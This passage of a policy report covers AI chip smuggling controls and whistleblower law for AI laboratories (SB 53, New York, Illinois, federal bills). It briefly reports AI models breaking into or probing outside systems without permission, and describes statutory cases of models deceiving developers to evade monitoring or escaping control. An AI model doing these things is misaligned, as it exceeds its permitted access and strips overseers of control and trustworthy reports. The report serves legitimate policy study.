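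Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has called it a victim. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had left by then. The directors also found that the company had not sold directly to known restricted parties, which is consistent with the charges because prosecutors describe Company-1 as a front. The company disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies and dismissed some of them, but it did not disclose what they had known.

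Other governments are still investigating. Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November of limited cooperation from the company, and that the company disputes this.

### The Chip Security Act: a reporting duty for companies

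Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching bill in the House. The bills' main purpose is to make exported AI chips traceable. At the time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his remark with reports of controlled chips being sold openly in Shenzhen.

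The bill has also contained a duty to report, which became weaker as the text changed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, a few days after the Super Micro charges. That version would have required chip manufacturers to share credible information about possible diversion with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This is close to an ordinary duty to report, in which someone who learns something must pass it on. But if the duty covers only chip manufacturers, it applies to Nvidia and not to Super Micro, which builds servers. In that case, the doubts that led Super Micro's compliance staff to hold shipments would have triggered the duty only if Nvidia had learned of them.

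Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a different text in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad, meaning a reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department's final rule "may include a reporting requirement" for cases where the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, but the department could leave that requirement out.

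The June text also changes the trigger for a report from having information that something is wrong, as in the committee's version, to lacking confirmation that everything is right. For example, if a data centre in Thailand loses its connection and its chips are still not responding after a reasonable time for repairs, the company would have to report them, even though nobody suspects a crime. But if the chips respond normally and a salesman sees an email arranging to move them to Shenzhen next month, the June text would require no report, because the mechanism has not failed.

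This kind of trigger spares companies from judging which rumours are credible, and it catches tampering, which the amendment expressly includes. Companies also cannot avoid the duty by deliberately staying ignorant. But the duty no longer covers what employees know unless the equipment also shows it.

How well it would work depends on the mechanism. The amendment allows several kinds, including periodic on-site audits, signed statements from trusted American companies that all their chips are accounted for, and location checks by signal. In a signal check, a server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in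 Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away.

The Super Micro allegations show why the choice between in-person inspections and signal checks matters. A replica with a real serial number may get past an auditor who inspects it in person. The mechanism would then have wrongly confirmed that the chips were in place, and no report would have been due. A replica cannot answer a signal with the identity of a working chip. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded that signal checks were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

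The June amendment leaves the Commerce Department to decide who would have to report, once it has asked the public which categories of "persons" the rule should cover. Exporters and chip designers are the obvious candidates. Firms that only manufacture chips designed by others are exempt.

A separate clause would let the department keep a register of exported chips, with their locations and users, and demand information for it from "any person" involved in activities including the chips' design, sale, physical security, oversight and distribution. In American statutes "person" normally includes both companies and human beings, so a data-centre guard or engineer could in principle receive such a demand. They would have to answer, because breaking any requirement under the amendment would violate the Export Control Reform Act, but they would not have to volunteer anything before the department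 asked.

By November, the Senate had added the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Support grew that month after news reports about Huang's relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia and is under US criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules.

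On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to keep all three measures in the final package. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported the next day that they had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the text. She describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring but does not mention a duty to report, so until the text appears, it is unclear whether that duty is compulsory, optional or gone. The measure is very likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. On the June timetable, the Commerce Department would then have a year to write its rule, and no company would have to report anything under it until about the end of 2027.

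### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking software

The semiconductor industry opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Foster has since told reporters that Nvidia's representatives privately assured him that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for this account is Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. In October, Nvidia argued that the amount of diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power that China already has.

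Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. It verifies chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

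A company that requires this of its customers can hardly keep arguing that tracking is unworkable. But a contract is easier to relax than a statute, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia also supports the government's checks but has not promised to alert BIS whenever a chip turns up in the wrong place.

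Tracking would do little about rented computing power. If a Shanghai company uses rented chips in Malaysia without a licence, the chips are still at their declared location, so a location check would find nothing wrong. Under the June amendment, officials would study ways to detect both illegal access and diversion, but the mechanism they must require in the first year would cover only diversion. The engineer who recognises the customer from its user accounts would still have information that the tracking software does not record.

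Foster plans a bill for next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it connected. This would go further than the Chip Security Act, which would only locate a smuggled chip. The June amendment does not oblige the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act: money and protection for individuals

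The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, instead gives individuals an incentive to report smuggling. It doesn't require them to report, and it requires nothing of companies. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote it to help BIS, which has few investigators for the size of the problem. Rounds's office cites at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

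Under the bill, as Mangalorean describes it, BIS would have 120 days to open a secure website for tips. A person whose original information led to a successful enforcement action could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, from a fund supplied by those fines. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a report it judged credible and update the informant every 30 days. It would also have to keep the informant's identity confidential. The bill itself forbids employers to retaliate.

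Two groups could not collect awards: federal employees acting within the scope of their duties, and people with links to terrorism or sanctions lists. The first exclusion would stop an export inspector from collecting an award for work the government already pays for. Neither exclusion would disqualify an engineer in Malaysia merely for being foreign.

Payments to informants could be very large because the civil penalty for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. For the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, the maximum penalty would be $1.02 billion, and an informant would receive between $102 million and $306 million of it. The actual fine might be a small fraction of this, and the informant is paid only from what the government collects.

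That condition matters more in chip smuggling than in most financial fraud. Erich Grunewald, who studies computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which relabels the chips, ships them on and then disappears. BIS can't collect much once the company is gone. An accurate tip about a shell company in Malaysia might therefore earn nothing, even though an equally accurate one about a large American manufacturer could make the informant rich. A warning that stops a shipment before it leaves might also earn little, because there may be no completed violation to fine.

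American law already offers some rewards for informants, but they fit chip smuggling poorly. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. According to National Law Review, it covers fraud involving federal funds or money owed to the government, such as tariff evasion. Someone who smuggles servers out of the country usually owes the government no money on them. The Justice Department's programme for corporate whistleblowers fits better, but it is a pilot.

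The Stop Stealing our Chips Act is unlikely to pass the House this year. The December agreement on the defence package covers three other chip measures but not this one. Unless the House passes the bill separately before the new Congress takes office on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Congress could therefore enact chip tracking without any new protection for informants.

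### Whether paying informants works

Supporters of rewards often point to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets and pays informants the same 10 to 30 percent. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. This shows that a rewards programme can lead to substantial cases, but not how many of those informants would have come forward unpaid or how many frauds the SEC would have found by itself. The SEC also deals mostly with firms whose assets it can reach, unlike a distributor that has vanished.

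To learn about the informants themselves, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, going through interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields on the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards. They gave a range where the sources did not settle a point.

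At least 26 of the 30 people (87 percent) had a moral motive, and eight (27 percent) had a financial one. Some had both. Employers or others retaliated against between 17 and 20 of them (57 to 67 percent), and four received death threats. Reporting harmed the career prospects of roughly half. Nearly all were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80 percent had gone outside it by their last report.

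Beri and Baker conclude that an AI whistleblower programme should pay informants. Money played a part in more than a quarter of the cases even though rewards were rarely offered, so they expect it to matter more where rewards exist. The same figures could as easily support not paying. If nearly everyone who reported had a moral reason, perhaps the government could concentrate on protecting informants instead.

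This sample can't be used to settle the question, because it contains only people who spoke up and succeeded, while a reward is meant to persuade people who would otherwise stay silent. Beri and Baker did collect some information on colleagues who kept quiet, but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish. The sample is also skewed towards famous cases. Journalists are more likely to write about a principled employee who loses her job than about one who reports anonymously, collects a reward and keeps working. For this reason, the 13 percent share who reported anonymously is almost certainly too low, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, and the retaliation figure may be too high.

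Thirty cases is also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all whistleblowers, finding financial motives in eight of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 46 percent. The figures show what can happen to whistleblowers, but they are little help in estimating how many more people would come forward for a reward.

Beri and Baker cite an older, somewhat more relevant study, in which Kesselheim and colleagues examined people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act and stood to receive 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. The plaintiffs most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons, so the prospect of payment does not seem to drive out moral motives. However, people who have just won a large sum have good reason to describe themselves as altruists, and this study too covers only people who came forward.

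The case for payment is stronger when the payment is treated as compensation for risk. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that her report will lead to a collected fine of $10 million. A 10 percent award would be $1 million, with an expected value of $50,000. That is less than many data-centre engineers earn in a year, and she may well lose her job. In a modest case like this, protection from dismissal is probably worth more to her than the award. Fear of retaliation discouraged people in over 40 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, which also suggests that payment without protection would leave out many people with the best information.

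Critics object that rewards attract weak or self-serving tips. The bill partly addresses this by paying nothing for a tip that leads to no fine. But tips are easy to send, and somebody at BIS has to read each one. If a thousand people report every bulk order of Nvidia chips in Singapore, the one report about dummy servers may wait a long time. The 60-day deadline helps only after BIS has judged a report credible. Beri and Baker therefore recommend enough staff and money to sort the tips. Their sample includes the case of Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst. He repeatedly told the SEC that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, years before it collapsed in 2008, but the SEC failed to act on his warnings.

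A tip can be accurate even if the informant has a selfish motive. A distributor that wants to ruin a competitor may have excellent records of the competitor's shipments. People who took part in a scheme may know the most about it, and between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in what they reported. A government has to pay such people to get their evidence, but if it pays them freely, it may reward someone for a crime he helped to plan.

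A more serious difficulty is that an informant can gain by waiting while more chips leave the country, because the award is a share of the fine and the maximum fine rises with the value of the goods. Someone who noticed Company-1 in early 2024 might have hoped for a far larger award a year later. The requirement for original information discourages waiting, since a colleague who reports first could take the whole award. This deterrent is weakest when only one person has worked out what is happening.

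Rewards would also change how companies behave. If any employee could earn millions of dollars by writing to BIS, a compliance department that found a suspicious customer would have even more reason to submit its self-disclosure before an employee did so. It would also have a reason to share its suspicions with fewer people, which would leave fewer people able to report them.

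## AI laboratories: from OpenAI's exit agreements to California's SB 53

Researchers at AI laboratories often can't point to a crime when they report a danger, as someone reporting chip smuggling can, because a company may lawfully build a model that its own staff consider dangerous. In 2024 some researchers said publicly that their contracts and the law discouraged them from warning anyone. California responded with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to report certain incidents and protects some employees who report dangers, but it does not require any employee to report them.

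### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the terms would have stopped people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even using public facts. San Francisco Public Press reported that William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, later told a Senate committee that signatories could not even reveal that they had signed.

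Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to leave the terms out of future contracts. No court or regulator had ordered it to, and American law still lets people sign away most of their rights to speak. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before she knows what a court would do.

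Lawyers for current and former employees also complained to the SEC, the securities regulator. They argued that the agreements broke an SEC rule that forbids nondisclosure agreements from preventing people from reporting securities violations to the agency. But the rule could protect only reports of securities violations, and a researcher who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is not usually reporting one.

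### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
- They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
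- They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

None of these would oblige anyone to report. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would in practice decide when the other channels had failed. LawAI points out that public disclosure can be dangerous if it helps hostile governments or criminals reproduce a model's capabilities.

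The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they worried about were not illegal. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. If the company released the model anyway without breaking any law, California's whistleblower statute at the time would not have protected a tester who told the government.

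Trade-secret law had the same gap. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity did not cover a tester who revealed confidential results about a danger that violated no law.

### What SB 53 requires of companies

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Stricter rules apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January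 2026, and only OpenAI was a large one.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
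- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore probably excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model.

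If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, all except deception by a model require harm that has already happened. LawAI therefore concludes that the 24-hour rule will mostly apply when one harm has occurred and more is about to follow.

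California legislators may have intended something broader. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of a developer that detects that its model has helped develop a bioweapon. A court might take that into account, but the definition does not clearly cover a weapon that nobody has yet used.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including US and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). SB 53 probably did not require the companies to report these incidents to California unless a break-in injured someone or involved the kind of deception the act describes.

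Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow the framework, although honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

A large developer that breaks these rules or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The act also instructs smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but this instruction falls short of a full duty because the act sets no penalty for ignoring it.

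The act also does not specify when a company "discovers" an incident. If a researcher has seen a model disable its monitoring but has told nobody, it is unclear whether the 15 days have begun. To be safe, a company should make sure it learns of such incidents quickly, even though the act does not require the researcher to report them internally.

### What employees may report

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety and could extend to information-security staff, but a court could limit it to a small team.

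A covered employee may report that her employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, not proof, and the company need not have broken any law. The 2024 signatories had lacked protection for reporting dangers that broke no law. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

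A frontier developer may not retaliate against her for this or use a contract to prevent it. That would rule out an exit agreement as sweeping as OpenAI's, at least for covered employees. It would not clearly rule out an agreement that allowed reports to the authorities but banned public criticism, because SB 53 does not protect statements to the public. For example, it does not cover what the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on X when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

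Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director the report accuses. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who makes a sincere report on weak grounds may therefore have no claim under the act if the company identifies her and retaliates. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify who made an anonymous report.

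If a whistleblower sues for retaliation, she must show that her report contributed to what the company did to her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. She can also ask for an early court order to stop the retaliation while the case continues. These rights probably deter a rich company more than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation.

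SB 53 requires companies to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under its whistleblower section, but that section does not require employees to report anything, either internally or to the state.

### The older law that covers every employee

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is much older than SB 53 and protects employees in every industry. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The employer may not retaliate or adopt a policy against such reports.

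SB 53 made this older section more useful by making several bad practices illegal. A large developer that releases a model without following its own published safety framework now breaks the law, so any of its California employees, including an accountant or a receptionist, can report it. The same applies if the company hides an incident it had to report or misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

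Employees who report a danger that breaks no law still have to meet the narrower conditions of SB 53, so it often helps to look for a violation. A marketing employee who tells the Attorney General that a model is too dangerous to release may have no protection, but she is protected if she has good reason to think that the company's public safety claims about catastrophic risk are false.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents as well. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they and developers can file confidential reports. The state must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, so LawAI's criticism that the external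 channels have no confidentiality requirement seems too harsh on the hotline.

### Three people who might report

#### A safety researcher

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer in San Francisco finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Her managers read her results and decide to release the model on Friday.

She is almost certainly a covered employee. A virus could kill more than 50 people in a single incident, and biological weapons are on the act's list, so she may tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, but she doesn't have to. The company has no incident to report because nobody has been hurt, but it must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model.

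Safety researchers and testers report risks as part of their routine work, so an employer may argue that their reports are not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call this the problem of "duty speech". Section 1102.5 applies whether or not making the disclosure is part of the employee's job. The new section in SB 53 has no such wording, and a company's lawyers could argue that legislators left it out on purpose.

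That argument would probably fail. SB 53 protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks, and it expressly covers reports to their managers. If it excluded reports made as part of that job, it would protect hardly anyone who reports internally. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But no researcher would want to be the first to test this, and the legislature could have settled the question by adding one sentence.

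If her tests had shown that the model was excellent at designing conventional bombs, she would be in a much weaker position. Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons, so the danger would count only if the model itself acted without human oversight or escaped control. Otherwise, she would need to find a violation of law to report.

#### A data-centre contractor

A self-employed technician works in a Californian data centre that a frontier developer uses. One night he notices someone copying an enormous file, apparently the weights of an unreleased model, to a server he doesn't recognise.

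SB 53 doesn't protect the contractor because it covers only employees. The developer doesn't have to report the theft of the weights as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or injury. The contractor can use the state's public portal, but what he has to report doesn't clearly fit the definition of an incident, and officials don't have to review it. He could also go to the police, since stealing the weights is a crime, but the developer could then refuse to hire him again. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that he is an employee.

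His position would improve if a staffing firm employed him. Section 1102.5 would then forbid the firm to punish him for reporting the theft to the police, though it is less clear whether it would forbid the developer to ask the firm for somebody else. If the data centre were in Texas and his contract were governed by Texas law, California's Labor Code would not protect him.

#### An engineer who learns about another company

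An engineer at a Californian AI laboratory learns from a former colleague that a Shanghai company is training a model on 1,500 H100s rented from a data centre in Malaysia. The colleague sends her messages from the sales staff, which show that the data centre knows who the customer is and has no export licence.

SB 53 does not help her, because its whistleblower section covers only the activities of the developer that employs her. The Shanghai company probably isn't a frontier developer either, since those chips would need more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. A computing project can therefore be large enough to need an American export licence but far too small for California's law to cover.

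Section 1102.5 does help, because unlicensed rental on this scale would violate federal regulations and the section also covers violations by companies other than her employer. She may therefore report the rental to BIS, and her employer may not punish her for it, even if the Shanghai company is one of its best customers. Her evidence is second-hand, but the messages probably give her reasonable cause to believe the law was broken.

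She has less protection if nobody has broken the law. If the other company were training a frightening model on lawfully bought chips in Texas, section 1102.5 would not apply because there would be no violation to report, and SB 53 would not apply because she doesn't work there. She could still write to the government, but neither law would protect her job.

### Whether California narrowed the law too much

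Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The legislature removed every group except employees between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

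The narrower scope dismayed some early supporters. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. San Francisco Public Press, which interviewed them, compared SB 53 with federal aviation, motor vehicle and railway laws. It found that those laws protect contractors and cover reports of any safety hazard.

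Its comparison also lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, which is wrong for covered employees. The act protects them when they report a danger, and "reasonable cause to believe" requires much less than certainty that harm will follow. But Rosenberg is right that the size of the danger matters. An employee who reasonably expects 30 deaths does not meet the threshold, and even experts find it difficult to estimate the toll of a new technology.

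Legal protection also depends on the kind of danger an employee reports. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harm to children from a chatbot, so to be protected she would have to show that she had reported a violation of law.

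Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Trade secrets are a better reason to limit where people may report than who may report, because a contractor who writes to the Attorney General reveals no more to competitors than an employee who does. Gandhi's worry about unfair use is stronger, because each additional protected person could sue when a contract ends.

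The best defence of SB 53 may be that it protects some researchers, whereas a broader bill might have been vetoed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after intense opposition from the industry. Nobody can know whether SB 53 would also have failed if it had still covered contractors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said afterwards that he could not recall the details of the late changes.

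Another criticism, made by Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, is that the act leaves employees with the moral burden of reporting a concrete danger before it causes harm, at the risk of their careers. This is largely correct, because a company that knows of a specific danger has to summarise its assessments but does not have to alert the state immediately. The act could have placed that duty on the company, which has lawyers and does not risk losing a visa, as some employees do.

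Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will demand detailed risk assessments from developers. The law as enacted lets the office set up a way to receive the summaries, but does not clearly let it decide what they must contain.

Even a protected report may achieve little. LawAI observes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually sceptical. From 1 January 2027, the state must produce annual anonymised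 summaries of incidents and employee reports, which should show whether anyone is using the system.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53 but give companies less time to report incidents. The table also includes the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect individuals but not require companies to report incidents.

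| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Who has protection when reporting a lawful danger | Employees in risk roles | Employees and contractors | Employees | Employees, former employees and contractors |
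| Must an individual report? | No | No | No | No |

New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and has no 50-person threshold. Illinois already had a similar general law. In both states, the researcher who discovered that a model was good at designing bombs would have a much stronger case than in California.

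Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that a developer's 72 hours to report an incident begin once it learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. This standard is clearer than California's, which starts the clock on "discovering" an incident. From 2028, large developers must also hire outside auditors every year to check whether they comply.

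National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates the start of Illinois's incident reporting and whistleblower protection rules to January 2028. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, finds that only the framework and audit requirements start then, and that the rest of the act takes effect in January 2027. METR cites the individual sections of the act, so its reading is probably safer. Companies would be wise to prepare for January 2027 in any case.

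Illinois has also created something close to a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file listing its ownership and contacts. It must renew the statement every year and pay a fee. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company large enough to need one. SB 315 also amends Illinois's general whistleblower law to protect anyone who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect disclosures to the press.

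The federal bill would protect people in every state. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it already meets most of the standards for a good whistleblower law. A person could report to a regulator, the US Attorney General, a member of Congress or a manager. Her employer could not use a nondisclosure agreement against a protected report, and if it retaliated, she could get her job back with double back pay.

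The bill deals awkwardly with dangers that break no law. It covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, so a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues point out that a company could defend itself by showing that it had done something, however superficial. The bill also protects reports of federal violations but not of state ones, so it would protect a report of an SB 53 breach only if the breach also violated federal law or amounted to a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger.

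Outside evaluators would still lack protection. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may know more about a model's dangers than most of the developer's staff, but she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. A technician whom a staffing firm sends to a laboratory may also lack protection.

Legal 500 reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed. Like the chip informants' bill, the bill will lapse on 3 January unless both houses pass it first.

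Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the states' incident rules with national ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes a sponsor's office as saying the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of all three states. If Congress passed both bills, a developer that hid an incident would be breaking federal law, and its employees and contractors could report that under the whistleblower act. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, their protection would depend largely on whether the states' whistleblower provisions survived.

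### What laboratories tell their staff

In California, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General without first telling anyone at work. Companies' own policies mostly encourage employees to report internally.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can go to managers or use an anonymous hotline, and the policy recognises their right to go to government agencies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to tell its responsible scaling officer that the company was breaking the policy. Reports about that officer's own conduct would go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise is close to the first principle of the "Right to Warn" letter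 and goes further than SB 53.

These policies permit staff to report concerns and give them a way to do it, but a company can usually change its policy more easily than a legislature can change a statute. SB 53 makes a reporting process harder to abandon if a large developer includes it in its published safety framework, because breaking that promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed to tell their workers every year about their whistleblower policy.

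Employees have good reasons to report a concern internally first. A colleague can stop a release in an afternoon, whereas a state official may need weeks to understand the problem. But an internal report also shows the company that somebody is worried, and in a small safety team the person who made it may not stay anonymous for long. The company may also ignore the report. Lau and colleagues cite a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

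METR advises people to consult a lawyer before using an internal or external channel, and lists organisations that can help them find or pay for one. The researcher with the virus results would have to consult a lawyer before Friday.

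## The European Union: developers must declare their largest models

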